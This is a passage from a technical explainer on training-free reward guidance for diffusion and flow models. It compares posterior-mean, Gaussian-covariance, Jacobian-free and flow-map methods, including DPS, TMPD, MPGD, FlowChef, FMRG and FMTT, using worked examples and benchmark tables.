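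| Variance v | Gradient at t = 0.5 | Relative to exact | Mean of outputs | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (DPS) | 2.00 (a - D) | 2.00 | 3.2 | 0.37 |
| 0.1 | 1.67 (a - D) | 1.67 | 3.0 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 (a - D) | 1.00 | 2.2 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 0.67 (a - D) | 0.67 | 1.6 | 0.72 |
| s^2 at each step | 1.00 (a - D) | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.58 |

The Gaussian's variance has to shrink as the noise does. At t = 0.5, where the true variance is 0.5, setting the Gaussian's variance to 0.1 makes the push 67% too strong, and setting it to 1 makes the push 33% too weak. A constant variance of 0.5 is correct at that moment, but it gives 1.44 times the correct push at t = 0.2 and only 0.56 times the correct push at t = 0.8.

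The number of samples, n, also matters. With n = 1 there is no second sample to compare with the first, and for this reward the average push equals that of DPS, however large v is.

### A formula for the spread

Song, Vahdat and colleagues (2023), in *Pseudoinverse-Guided Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems*, use R = r_t^2 I, where r_t depends on time. Their method (ΠGDM) is for inverse problems. Boys, Pidstrigach and colleagues (2023), in *Tweedie Moment Projected Diffusions for Inverse Problems*, explain the choice of r_t^2 as the variance that the posterior would have if the data were standard normal. In the notation here,

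r_t^2 = (1 - t)^2 / ((1 - t)^2 + t^2).

The data in the running example are standard normal, so the formula is exact there. If the data had variance 1/4 instead, the true posterior variance at t = 0.5 would be 0.2, but the formula would still give 0.5, and the push would be 30% too weak. With data of variance 4, the push would be 30% too strong. Rescaling the data can fix this in one dimension. Real images vary much more in some directions than in others, so no single scale factor works for every direction.

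For a linear measurement, the Gaussian likelihood from the previous section, with r_t^2 I as the posterior covariance, gives the gradient without any sampling:

grad V_t(x) ≈ J^T A^T (r_t^2 A A^T + sigma^2 I)^(-1) (y - A D)

DPS has the same formula without the r_t^2 term, so its theoretical push grows without limit as the measurement becomes precise. With the term, the push stays finite, and at sigma = 0 it becomes J^T (A^+ y - A^+ A D) / r_t^2, where the pseudoinverse A^+ maps a measurement back to the smallest output that would produce it. Only D has to be differentiable. Song, Vahdat and colleagues could therefore replace A with JPEG compression and A^+ with JPEG decoding, even though compression rounds its values and has no useful derivative.

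The method also multiplies the gradient by r_t^2 before adding it to the generation step. Without measurement noise, this factor cancels the 1/r_t^2 already in the gradient, so the assumed variance has no effect on the samples. Most of the ImageNet experiments used this noiseless version. With 100 steps, it performed about as well as diffusion models trained separately for enlargement, inpainting and JPEG restoration. These results are good evidence for the pseudoinverse and the weighting, but hardly any for the variance formula.

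### Reading the covariance off the denoiser

The trained network already contains the true posterior covariance. By Bayes' rule, the posterior weight of an outcome x_1 is proportional to

p_1(x_1) exp(-||x - t x_1||^2 / (2 (1 - t)^2)).

If x moves slightly, the logarithm of this weight changes at the rate (t x_1 - x)/(1 - t)^2. The derivative of any normalised weighted average equals the covariance between the quantity being averaged and the rate at which its log-weight changes. The term in x is the same for every outcome, so it drops out of the covariance, leaving

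J = dD/dx = t/(1 - t)^2 × Sigma, or Sigma = ((1 - t)^2 / t) J.

This is the second-order Tweedie formula. If a small change in the noisy state shifts the predicted output a lot, many outcomes are still possible. In the running example at t = 0.5, D' = 1 and the formula gives 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, the true variance.

Boys and colleagues built Tweedie Moment Projected Diffusions (TMPD) on this identity. They use the Gaussian with the true mean and the true covariance, which is the closest Gaussian to the posterior in KL divergence. For a linear measurement the gradient becomes

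J^T A^T (A Sigma A^T + sigma^2 I)^(-1) (y - A D).

This formula assumes a Gaussian shape and also ignores how Sigma changes with x. Differentiating Sigma would require second derivatives of the network, so TMPD treats it as constant. For Gaussian data Sigma is constant, and Boys and colleagues prove that the sampler then reaches the correct distribution. They also bound the error for data whose density is a Gaussian multiplied by a factor between 1/M and M, and this bound goes to zero as M approaches 1. Two narrow, well-separated modes would require a very large M, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

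### What the covariance costs

An image of 256 × 256 pixels in three colours consists of 196,608 numbers, so the Jacobian has about 39 billion entries and takes up 155 GB at four bytes each. One backward pass computes one row. For a linear measurement, the sampler needs only A Sigma A^T, which takes one backward pass per measured number, but a photograph reduced fourfold in each direction still has 12,288 numbers. The sampler would have to repeat those passes at every generation step and then solve a linear system with 12,288 unknowns.

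Keeping only the diagonal of J avoids the linear system but not the backward passes, because autodifferentiation has no direct way to extract a diagonal. Boys and colleagues therefore replace each diagonal entry with the sum of its row, which takes a single backward pass. A row sum is a pixel's own variance plus its covariances with all the other pixels (up to the common factor). For two pixels with variance 1 and correlation 0.9, it gives 1.9 instead of 1. Overstating the variance makes the push too weak. For inpainting and super-resolution, they reduce this error by masking out entries that cannot contribute to the diagonal of A Sigma A^T. The resulting sampler is about 1.5 times slower than DPS and doesn't suit operators that mix many pixels together. For those, they point to a 2024 method that solves the linear system by conjugate gradients, which needs only matrix-vector products, not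 the matrix itself.

Another shortcut takes the covariance from finished samples. Linhart, Cardoso and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion posterior sampling for simulation-based inference in tall data settings*, generate a batch of outputs with about 100 sampling steps, compute their covariance Sigma_0, and then use

Sigma_t = (Sigma_0^(-1) + t^2/(1 - t)^2 × I)^(-1)

throughout. Setting Sigma_0 = I recovers ΠGDM. This covariance is the same at every noisy state, which is correct only for Gaussian data, but it doesn't require a derivative of the network.

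Linhart and colleagues compared a constant covariance with a Jacobian-based one on the task of inferring a simulator's parameters from many observations, where the sampler combines one score per observation and weights them by inverse covariances. With exact scores, the Jacobian version was extremely accurate. They also added a small artificial error to the scores in a Gaussian problem with 10 parameters and 32 observations, and measured the sliced Wasserstein distance to the true answer (the typical distance between one-dimensional projections of two sets of samples). With 50 steps, the distance was 0.17 for the constant covariance and 3.14 for the Jacobian version, which needed 1,000 steps to reach 0.25.

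With trained networks on standard benchmark problems, the Jacobian version diverged whenever it combined more than one observation, unless the samples were clipped to a fixed range. With clipping, it performed about as well as the constant covariance. Adding up 32 imperfect scores amplifies their errors, so steering toward a single reward is probably less fragile. But training penalises errors only in the network's prediction, so a network that predicts well can still have an inaccurate derivative.

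### Two separated modes

A Gaussian with the correct mean and covariance can still be a poor approximation if the posterior isn't Gaussian. If the data are at -1 and +1, equally common, and a noisy state has D = 0, the posterior variance is 1, so the matching Gaussian is N(0, 1). Its density peaks at 0, midway between the two possible outputs, and fewer than 10% of its samples fall within 0.1 of either.

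For the reward -(x^2 - 1)^2, which is zero at both outputs, exact guidance is zero everywhere. At t = 0.5 and x = 0.27, where D = 0.5, DPS adds an erroneous guidance term of 2.25 lambda toward +1. LGD-MC has a larger error here, even with the correct variance of 0.75. For a weak reward, the average slope of the reward over N(0.5, 0.75) is -3 and the Jacobian is 1.5, so the guidance term is -4.5 lambda. This is twice the size of the DPS error and points toward the empty region between the modes. The Gaussian puts many samples beyond +1, where the reward falls steeply, and moving D toward 0 brings them back toward +1.

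Linear measurements are more forgiving. With the same data and D = 0, suppose the measurement is y = 1. Exact guidance corresponds to a particular shift in the posterior mean, and each approximation implies its own:

| Measurement noise sigma | Exact shift | DPS | Gaussian with true covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The Gaussian approximation is much better than DPS when the measurement is precise, which is where DPS does worst, and slightly worse when the measurement is noisy. So good results on linear inverse problems don't necessarily carry over to learned rewards.

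With an image generator, LGD-MC adds independent noise to each pixel of the blurry image that DPS scores early in sampling, so the reward model still scores images unlike those it was trained on. Using the posterior's true covariance would give more plausible variations than this noise, but adding them to a blend of different pictures usually gives another blend. Averaging more of these scores reduces the random error but not the bias. Potaptchik and colleagues describe both the point estimate and the Gaussian as biased approximations that often fail when the posterior has several modes.

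### Tests against known posteriors

The most direct comparison of these methods is by Boys and colleagues (2023), who used a mixture of 25 Gaussians, for which the correct distribution given a linear measurement is known exactly. They used 20 random measurement operators for each setting. The table shows sliced Wasserstein distances (lower is better) as ranges over three levels of measurement noise.

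| Data dimensions | Numbers measured | DPS | ΠGDM | TMPD | TMPD, diagonal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 4.7–5.2 | 1.5–2.6 | 0.9–1.6 | 0.9–1.8 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.5–3.5 | 1.6–2.3 | 0.7–0.9 | 1.7–3.3 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.7–2.5 | 1.8–3.8 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.4–0.9 |
| 800 | 1 | 5.7–6.8 | 2.0–3.5 | 1.5–3.1 | 1.4–3.7 |
| 800 | 4 | 0.9–1.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.4–0.9 | 0.7–1.1 |

The full covariance did better than DPS in nearly every setting, even though the data had 25 modes. The versions that need less compute were less reliable. With eight dimensions and four measured numbers, ΠGDM did worse than DPS at two of the three noise levels, so using a wrong spread can be worse than using none. With two measured numbers, the diagonal version also did worse than DPS at two noise levels.

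On images, where only the row-sum shortcut was practical, TMPD's advantage over DPS depended on the noising process. For fourfold enlargement with measurement noise of 0.05, TMPD had an FID of 32.1 against 105.9 for DPS under a process that adds noise without shrinking the data. Under the process for which the DPS settings were developed, DPS was slightly better, at 29.3 against 32.7 for TMPD.

More recent work uses local Gaussians instead of a single one. Duston and Bui Thanh (2026), in *Variance Reduced Diffusion Sampling via Target Score Identity*, estimate the score from a fixed set of reference samples instead of a trained network. They weight each sample by how likely it is to have produced the current noisy state, and combine two estimates:

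- The Tweedie estimate is (t m - x)/(1 - t)^2, where m is the weighted average of the samples. It becomes noisy near the end of generation, as the denominator shrinks.
- The target-score estimate is 1/t times the weighted average of grad log p_1 at the samples. It becomes noisy near the beginning.

The errors of the two estimates tend to have opposite signs. In the running example they cancel completely if the Tweedie estimate has weight s^2 and the other has weight 1 - s^2, which gives the exact score, -x/q, for any m. In general, the blend uses the weight that minimises the estimated variance at each state and time. If grad log p_1 is unknown, Duston and Bui Thanh fit a small Gaussian, with a diagonal or low-rank-plus-diagonal covariance, to the neighbours of each reference sample. The posterior then becomes a weighted collection of local Gaussians, which can represent several modes. For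 steering, they multiply the sample weights by the likelihood, which plays the role of exp(lambda r).

They tested the blend on a fluid-flow problem, recovering 24 coefficients of the initial state from 50 noisy velocity readings. The reference was a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) run on the exact posterior.

| Measure (lower is better) | Tweedie only | Blend | MCMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the MCMC samples | 0.126 | 0.090 | 0 |
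| Mismatch with the exact posterior's score | 15.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Error in the recovered coefficients | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| Error in the predicted readings | 0.098 | 0.103 | 0.096 |

The second row is the stronger evidence because it doesn't treat the chains, which had only 2,000 iterations, as the truth. Unlike DPS, the Tweedie baseline averages over real samples, so the table measures what local shape information adds, not how inaccurate posterior-mean guidance is. In a deblurring test on handwritten digits reduced to 15 dimensions, the low-rank version cut the distance to a reference posterior from 0.188 to 0.109.

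Duston and Bui Thanh also varied the dimension and the noise on mixtures whose posteriors are known exactly. The blend helped most at intermediate noise in up to 12 dimensions, and its advantage was smaller by 24 dimensions. In high dimensions it deteriorated more than the Tweedie estimate alone, because nearly all the weight falls on a few reference samples and the estimated blending weight becomes unreliable.

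## Leaving out the Jacobian

Posterior-mean guidance and its Gaussian versions differentiate the reward with respect to the noisy state, so every step needs a backward pass through the generative network. Another family of methods saves this computation by stopping the gradient at the predicted output D. These methods compute the gradient of the reward with respect to D and move the sample in that direction, ignoring how D depends on the noisy state.

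### The update with and without the Jacobian

Exact guidance shifts the predicted output by ((1 - t)^2/t) grad V_t. With the posterior-mean estimate of V_t, and the identity J = t/(1 - t)^2 × Sigma from the previous section, the two updates are:

- with the Jacobian: shift = lambda ((1 - t)^2/t) J^T grad r(D) = lambda Sigma grad r(D)
- without it: shift = c_t grad r(D), where c_t is a number that the user chooses

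Leaving out the Jacobian therefore amounts to replacing the posterior covariance with a single number. Yu and colleagues note that practitioners often make this simplification.

He, Murata and colleagues (2023), in *Manifold Preserving Guided Diffusion*, introduced the best-known version, MPGD. Each step of size h does three things:

1. It calls the network once to get the velocity b, the predicted output D = x + (1 - t) b and the predicted noise x - t b.
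2. It moves the predicted output uphill on the reward, to D + c_t grad r(D).
3. It mixes the moved output with the unchanged noise prediction, in the proportions for time t + h.

*How to Guide Your Flow* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows that for a flow model this equals an ordinary generation step plus (t + h) c_t grad r(D). *FlowChef* (Patel, Wen and colleagues, 2025) adds s grad r(D) with a constant s. Neither term shrinks in proportion to the step size, so doubling the number of steps roughly doubles the total guidance unless the user retunes its strength. *TILT* (Dutta and colleagues) still uses the shortcut, applying MPGD's update.

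How much memory and time leaving out the Jacobian saves depends on what else must be differentiated. On a small model that generates 64 × 64 pixel images, Patel and colleagues measured 0.43 GB and 4.3 seconds for FlowChef, compared with 1.16 GB and 12.8 seconds for DPS. Stable Diffusion generates a compressed code that a decoder turns into an image, so the gradient still has to pass through the decoder and the reward model. When He and colleagues steered it toward the style of a reference picture, MPGD used 15.5 GB, compared with 17.3 GB for FreeDoM, which keeps the Jacobian, and 10.8 GB for unguided generation.

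### What the Jacobian does

Take Gaussian data with two independent directions, one with variance 1 and the other with variance 0.01. For variance v, the Jacobian's factor is

D' = t v / ((1 - t)^2 + t^2 v).

The factor measures how much the predicted output still depends on the noisy state. The last column of the table shows the result of replacing both factors with one number, chosen to be correct for the wide direction.

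| t | Factor, variance 1 | Factor, variance 0.01 | Push in the narrow direction too strong by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.001 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 1.18 | 0.17 | 6.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.10 | 0.50 | 2.2 |

A schedule for c_t can reproduce the second column, because it sets one number at each time, but it can't reproduce the second and third columns together.

To see the effect on finished outputs, let the reward be minus the squared distance to the point (3, 3), with lambda = 1, and run a deterministic sampler:

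| | Mean, wide direction | Mean, narrow direction |
|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 2.0 | 0.06 |
| Posterior-mean guidance with the Jacobian | 3.2 | 0.06 |
| The same with one number in its place | 3.2 | 0.86 |

The data have a standard deviation of 0.1 in the narrow direction, so 0.86 is more than eight standard deviations from typical data, even after the remaining sampling steps have partly corrected the error. By the end of sampling, a push made at t = 0.5 shrinks to 20% of its original size in the narrow direction and grows to 141% in the wide one.

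For images, the narrow directions are changes that would make a picture stop looking like a photograph, such as faint pixel patterns. A neural reward model may respond strongly to such patterns, and the Jacobian keeps the sampler from adding them to raise the reward.

### The tangent-space result

Huang and colleagues prove a sharper version of this for the flow map, the network that jumps from a noisy state to the end of its deterministic path. Assuming that all the data lie on a smooth surface in the space of possible outputs, they prove that the transposed Jacobian of the flow map removes the normal part of any reward gradient, which is the part perpendicular to the surface.

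The proof starts with a small change to the noisy state in an arbitrary direction w, which moves the endpoint by J w. Because every endpoint lies on the surface, this movement must be tangent to it. A normal vector n is therefore perpendicular to J w for every w, so J^T n = 0.

If the data lie on a circle, for instance, a reward that favours larger radii does not push the sample, but a reward that favours one side of the circle does. Huang and colleagues call this a projection onto the tangent space. That description is not exact, because the Jacobian also rescales and rotates the tangent part when it maps the gradient back to the noisy state.

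The Jacobian of the posterior mean has this property exactly when the surface is flat, because the posterior then has no variance in the normal directions. At the centre of the circle, by contrast, the posterior covers the circle evenly, so its covariance is the same in every direction and the Jacobian suppresses none of them.

The theorem's assumption also weakens the case for keeping the Jacobian. If the flow map sends every state to the surface, that includes states displaced by a push without the Jacobian. With an exact flow map and an unguided final jump, leaving out the Jacobian would waste part of each push but could not produce an output off the surface. The practical risk comes from the network's errors. He and colleagues point out that the network trains only on states close to where noisy data concentrate, so a large push in the normal direction can move the sample to a place where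 the network's predictions are unreliable.

### Why a constant Jacobian is not enough

Patel and colleagues justify the omission for rectified flows, models trained so that their paths from noise to data are nearly straight. In the notation here, they start from the chain rule,

J = I + (1 - t) B,

where B is the matrix of derivatives of the velocity with respect to the state. They then assume that the velocity is approximately linear in the state within small neighbourhoods, and that B is nearly constant there. Under these assumptions they treat J as a constant, which the step size can absorb. They add that J approaches the identity as t approaches 1.

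But a constant matrix can still scale different directions by different amounts, so a single number can't generally replace it. In the two-direction example, the velocity is linear and B is the same at every state, so both assumptions hold exactly, yet the push in the narrow direction is still 50 times too strong at t = 0.5. B also approaches the identity late in that direction, where its factor is only 0.50 at t = 0.9.

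Straight paths reduce the error but don't remove it. If each noise value travelled in a straight line to the matching data value, the factors at t = 0.5 would be 1 in the wide direction and 0.18 in the narrow one. Using one number for both would then be wrong by a factor of 5.5 instead of 50. Patel and colleagues compared the directions of the gradients with and without backpropagation, and found that for rectified flows the two aligned more closely as sampling approached the data. This doesn't establish how well they agree early in sampling.

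### Projecting with an autoencoder

He et al. prove that MPGD's updates stay close to where noisy states concentrate if the data lie in a flat subspace, the network is optimal and the reward gradient is already tangent to the data. They need the last condition because MPGD leaves out the Jacobian, which would have made the gradient tangent.

Their substitute is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a shorter code and reconstructs it. In MPGD-AE, the reward scores the reconstruction of D, and the gradient passes back through the autoencoder, which suppresses changes that the code can't represent. MPGD-Z instead takes the gradient step on the code and decodes the result. Latent models such as Stable Diffusion already work on a code, so He and colleagues apply the shortcut to them without another projection.

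The guarantee for this requires an autoencoder with no reconstruction error, which real ones don't achieve. *Guidance with Spherical Gaussian Constraint for Conditional Diffusion* (2024) criticises MPGD for relying heavily on pretrained autoencoders. He and colleagues tested the variants by generating 1,000 faces to resemble reference photographs, and measured image quality by KID (kernel Inception distance), which compares generated and real images in a similar way to FID.

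| Method | KID (lower is better) | Face mismatch (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 0.0442 | 1.39 | 3.4 |
| FreeDoM (with the Jacobian) | 0.0452 | 0.57 | 10.7 |
| MPGD, no projection | 0.0473 | 0.52 | 5.8 |
| MPGD-AE | 0.0467 | 0.53 | 7.8 |
| MPGD-Z | 0.0445 | 0.58 | 6.9 |

MPGD without projection matched the faces best but had the worst image quality. Both projections improved image quality but weakened the match. This would be expected if part of the unprojected update points away from realistic faces. The differences in KID are small, though, and the comparison with FreeDoM doesn't isolate the effect of the Jacobian. According to *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* (2024), FreeDoM also varies its step size over time and revisits selected steps.

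### When the Jacobian does harm

The exact Jacobian is proportional to a covariance matrix, so it can shrink a gradient but never reverse it. A trained network's Jacobian may not have this property, and Linhart and colleagues' sampler could diverge when it used the network's Jacobian. Patel and colleagues also describe the gradients of diffusion models as erratic compared with those of rectified flows.

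In image restoration, methods without the Jacobian often outperform methods with it. On the same pretrained flow models, FlowChef beat DPS by 2.1 to 5.2 dB of PSNR on easy versions of inpainting, deblurring and super-resolution, and by 0.1 to 2.7 dB on hard versions.

Huang and colleagues found a larger gap with FLUX.1-dev, a 12-billion-parameter image generator. They also tested two versions of their own method, Flow Map Reward Guidance (FMRG), which scores the endpoint of the flow map instead of the posterior mean. FMRG-J includes the flow map's Jacobian, and FMRG-E leaves it out. The table gives PSNR (higher is better) and FID (lower is better) for 1,000 photographs of dogs.

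| Method | Jacobian | 4× enlargement | Motion deblurring | Inpainting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | yes | 18.1 / 60.0 | 16.7 / 58.6 | 17.2 / 95.3 |
| FlowChef | no | 26.9 / 43.3 | 26.8 / 38.6 | 24.1 / 35.1 |
| FMRG-J | yes | 27.4 / 29.5 | 27.4 / 24.4 | 26.7 / 31.2 |
| FMRG-E | no | 27.1 / 25.5 | 27.3 / 23.1 | 26.1 / 24.7 |

The inpainting comparison between DPS and FlowChef comes closest to isolating the effect of the Jacobian. Both methods used 200 steps with one gradient update per step, and apart from the Jacobian they differed only in their tuned step sizes. Leaving out the Jacobian, as FlowChef does, raised PSNR by 7 dB.

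An unreliable Jacobian could explain this, but so could the weighting. Exact guidance multiplies the gradient by (1 - t)/t, which is 9 at t = 0.1 and offsets the small Jacobian there. Huang and colleagues list DPS's weight as constant, so its guidance is too weak early in sampling relative to later. For data of variance 1, the multiplier and the correct Jacobian nearly cancel, with a product of 1.10 at t = 0.1 and 1.00 at t = 0.5. A constant weight with no Jacobian is therefore nearly right through the first half of sampling.

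FMRG-J avoids the weighting problem by rescaling every push to the size of the network's velocity. This discards the Jacobian's effect on overall strength and keeps its effect on direction. With that change, the version with the Jacobian no longer does worse. FMRG-J had the higher PSNR in all six tests on dogs and human faces, while FMRG-E had the better FID in five. However, FMRG-J used 400 network calls per image, compared with 100 for FMRG-E.

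### FMRG-J and FMRG-E on learned rewards

The Jacobian's direction should matter more when the reward's highest scores lie far from real images. A restoration reward peaks at or near the original photograph, so its gradient mostly points toward realistic images anyway, but a learned preference model's gradient may not. Huang and colleagues tested this case by steering toward a combination of four preference and text-matching models, with about 3.4 billion parameters in total. They then scored the images on GenEval, whose object detector was not part of the reward.

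| Method | Network calls | GenEval accuracy | Seconds per image | GPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMRG-E | 100 | 0.766 | 34.5 | 39.8 GB |
| FMRG-J | 100 | 0.800 | 24.8 | 48.2 GB |
| FMRG-J | 20 | 0.770 | 5.5 | 48.2 GB |

FMRG-J improved most over FMRG-E on assigning the right colours to objects (0.772 against 0.685) and on counting (0.884 against 0.828), and it did not improve on spatial position. Leaving out the Jacobian reduced memory use by 17% but did not save time, because FMRG-E took three gradient steps at each guided step while FMRG-J took one, and each gradient step evaluates the reward models again.

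The 3.4-point difference does not measure the effect of the Jacobian alone, because it also includes the effects of those extra gradient steps and of FMRG-E's different rule for scaling its push. Both versions also stopped steering a quarter of the way through and finished with one unguided jump, which would remove some of the off-surface push that FMRG-E had added. A cleaner test would use the same number of gradient steps and the same scaling rule for both versions.

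## Following one deterministic path to its end

A flow map avoids the blur of the posterior mean. Its prediction is the endpoint X_{t,1}(x) of the model's deterministic path from the noisy state x, which is sharp and often takes only one network call. Methods built on it use the score of that endpoint in place of the value function:

V_t(x) ≈ lambda r(X_{t,1}(x))

Most published generators don't come with a flow map, but developers can distil one from an existing model. In *Test-time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025) used a flow map that took about four hours to distil from FLUX.1-dev on eight A100 GPUs.

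In the running example, the path from x at time t ends at x / sqrt(q), where q = (1 - t)^2 + t^2. At t = 0.2, the path from x = 1 ends at 1.21, while the posterior mean is 0.29. Over all noisy states at that time, the endpoints have a standard deviation of 1, like the data, but the standard deviation of the posterior means is only 0.24.

The endpoint of a deterministic path is a single outcome, but the value function averages over every outcome that could still follow. Holderrieth and colleagues reject deterministic flow maps as estimators of the value function for this reason.

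In the example with data split equally between -1 and +1 and the reward -(x^2 - 1)^2, DPS gave guidance of 2.25 lambda at t = 0.5 and x = 0.27, where the correct guidance is zero. The flow map sends every positive state to +1 and every negative state to -1. The endpoint's reward is therefore 0, and a small change in x doesn't alter it, so the flow map gives the correct guidance of zero.

Now suppose the reward rises linearly from 0 at -1 to 1 at +1. With lambda = 1, the tilted distribution puts 73% of outputs at +1. At the same noisy state, the exact gradient of the value function is 0.56 and the DPS gradient is 0.75, a third too large. The endpoint still doesn't change with x, and it contains no information about how close the sample came to ending elsewhere. The flow-map gradient is therefore still zero, and half the outputs stay at -1.

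### Steering as a control problem

Huang and colleagues derive Flow Map Reward Guidance (FMRG) without reference to the value function. They fix the starting noise, add a push u_t to the model's velocity, and look for the pushes that minimise

integral from 0 to 1 of ||u_t||^2 / (2 lambda) dt - r(x_1), where dx/dt = b_t(x) + u_t.

The first term penalises large pushes and the second rewards a good output. A larger lambda makes the penalty smaller relative to the reward. Once the noise is fixed, the problem is deterministic.

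Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard condition that any optimal control must satisfy, gives

u_t = lambda J^T grad r(x_1),

where x_1 is the endpoint of the *guided* path and J is its derivative with respect to the current state. The formula is circular. To compute the push now, the sampler needs the endpoint, which depends on all the pushes still to come.

If lambda is small, the later pushes are small too, and the guided path ends close to where the unguided path would have ended. The flow map supplies that endpoint, which gives the FMRG update:

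u_t(x) = lambda J^T grad r(X_{t,1}(x)), with J now the Jacobian of the flow map.

Huang and colleagues prove that this push differs from the optimal one by an amount of order lambda^2. The push itself is of order lambda, so halving lambda roughly halves the relative error. The proof assumes a smooth velocity and a smooth reward, and the constant in the error bound grows exponentially with how steeply the velocity changes across states. For data with well-separated modes, the velocity changes abruptly near the boundary between them, so the guarantee is weak there.

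A second argument gives the same formula for any lambda. Suppose the sampler applies a push u for a short time h and none afterward. The endpoint moves by about h J u, so the reward rises by about h grad r · J u, with a penalty of h ||u||^2 / (2 lambda) for pushing. The gain minus the penalty is largest at u = lambda J^T grad r. The update is therefore the best push for a sampler that will not push again, which is why Huang and colleagues call it greedy. In practice the sampler applies this update at every step without accounting for later pushes, so the total push is too large.

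Unlike exact guidance, the formula has no factor of (1 - t)/t. Exact guidance stays finite with that factor because its value function becomes flat as t approaches 0. The endpoint of a deterministic path still depends fully on the starting noise at t = 0, so the reward gradient doesn't vanish there, and the factor would make the guidance term infinite.

### From exact control to one Euler step

The simplest way to estimate the endpoint without a flow map is to take one Euler step, which follows the current velocity in a straight line for all the remaining time. That gives x + (1 - t) b_t(x), which is the posterior mean. With this substitution in both the endpoint and the Jacobian, greedy guidance becomes DPS, up to the weight on each step. Several known methods then fall into an order:

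| Endpoint | With the Jacobian | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| End of the guided path | Exact deterministic control | |
| End of the unguided path (flow map) | FMRG-J | FMRG-E |
| One Euler step (posterior mean) | DPS | FlowChef, FlowDPS, MPGD |

Two further methods, ReNO and D-Flow, use the gradient only at t = 0. They optimise the starting noise and then generate normally, so they cannot correct the path later. ReNO finds the endpoint with a one-step generator, and D-Flow backpropagates through a full numerical solution.

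This order ranks the methods by how close they are to the deterministic control problem. The order can differ for closeness to the tilted distribution. For example, with the straight-line reward above, DPS pushes in the right direction, while the flow map doesn't push at all.

### The Gaussian case

For Gaussian data and a quadratic reward, Huang and colleagues solve all three problems in closed form. With data N(0, 1), a reward peak at a = 3 and lambda = 1, the outputs are:

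| | Mean | Variance | Variance shrinks, for large lambda, like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 2.0 | 0.33 | 1/lambda |
| Exact deterministic control | 2.3 | 0.058 | 1/lambda^2 |
| Greedy guidance | 2.9 | 0.002 | exp(-2 pi lambda) |

The variances at lambda = 1 are not directly comparable, because lambda weighs reward against log-probability in the tilted distribution but sets how strongly the control is penalized in the control problem. The rates in the last column are a fairer comparison.

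Greedy guidance needs lambda = 0.35 to centre its outputs on 2, and exact control needs 0.64. At these settings, both have a variance of 0.11, a third of the correct value. In this one-dimensional example, the two methods produce the same family of distributions, because each shrinks every output's distance from the reward peak by a common factor. The greedy method's exponential collapse is therefore partly due to how lambda is defined. Tilting multiplies the mean's distance from the peak by 1/(1 + 2 lambda) but the standard deviation only by the square root of that factor, so no choice of lambda makes the deterministic methods match both the mean and the variance.

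### Stopping guidance early

Huang and colleagues recommend guiding only until some time t_stop and letting the unguided model finish. In the unit-variance example, this changes the final variance to

exp(-4 lambda arctan(t_stop / (1 - t_stop))).

With lambda = 1, stopping guidance at t = 0.46 gives the same variance as exact deterministic control, and stopping at t = 0.22 gives 0.33, the variance of the tilted distribution. But stopping early also moves the mean back, so at t_stop = 0.22 the outputs have a mean of 1.3, compared with 2 for the tilted distribution. In one dimension, stopping early has exactly the same effect as guiding the whole way with a smaller lambda.

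The benefit appears when the data are wider in some directions than in others. Take the two-direction example from the previous section, with variances 1 and 0.01 and a reward peak at (3, 3), and tune every method so that the wide direction centres on 2. The same formulas, applied to each direction separately, give:

| | lambda | Variance, wide direction | Mean, narrow direction |
|---|---|---|---|
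| Tilted distribution | 1 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| Exact deterministic control | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Greedy, whole path | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Greedy, stopped at t = 0.25 | 1.71 | 0.11 | 0.03 |

In the narrow direction, guiding the whole way puts the average output three standard deviations from the centre of the data, and exact control puts it five away. The late pushes cause this shift. The flow map's Jacobian in that direction is 0.13 at t = 0.25 and 0.74 at t = 0.9, so an early push mostly fades before it reaches the output, while most of a late one remains. Stopping guidance early removes the late pushes, but it doesn't restore the variance in the wide direction once lambda is retuned.

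The image experiments fit this account. On GenEval, FMRG-J with 100 network calls scored 0.779 when it guided the whole way and 0.800 when it stopped guiding at t = 0.25. Huang and colleagues chose the best settings separately for each stopping time, so weaker guidance alone doesn't explain the gain. In image restoration, where the reward peaks at the original photograph, stopping early helped with few network calls and made little difference with more.

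### A flow map with importance weights

Sabour and colleagues keep the tilted distribution as the target and use the flow map only to propose samples. Their method, Flow Map Trajectory Tilting (FMTT), runs the random version of the sampler and adds

(sigma_t^2 / 2) × lambda t grad r(X_{t,1}(x))

to the drift, where the gradient is with respect to x. The factor t switches the guidance on gradually. The aim is for the noisy states at time t to have density proportional to p_t(x) exp(lambda t r(X_{t,1}(x))), which is plain noise at t = 0 and the tilted distribution at t = 1.

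The drift alone doesn't achieve this, because the samples lag behind the moving target. Each sample therefore carries a weight that corrects for the lag. For a general guess at the reward of a noisy state, the log-weight grows at the rate at which that guess changes along the model's deterministic path, and computing it requires derivatives of the guess. With a flow map the formula simplifies. The endpoint is the same at every point of a deterministic path, so only the factor t changes, and the rate is just lambda r(X_{t,1}(x)). The final log-weight is lambda times the predicted reward averaged over the generation:

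log w = lambda × integral from 0 to 1 of r(X_{t,1}(x_t)) dt

With these weights, averages over many samples converge to averages under the tilted distribution if the flow map is accurate. In principle, the same correction works for a posterior-mean prediction, but a poor prediction puts nearly all the weight on a few samples.

Sabour and colleagues tested this on two-dimensional data in the shape of a ring, with a reward that favours a zigzag pattern. They ran 10,000 samples together and, whenever the weights became too uneven, resampled, which means copying high-weight samples and dropping low-weight ones. They compared the outputs with exact samples from the tilted distribution, using the sliced Wasserstein distance. The results after 500 steps were:

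| Reward evaluated at | Distance to the target | Mean reward | Resampling steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The noisy state itself | 0.857 | 0.972 | 155 |
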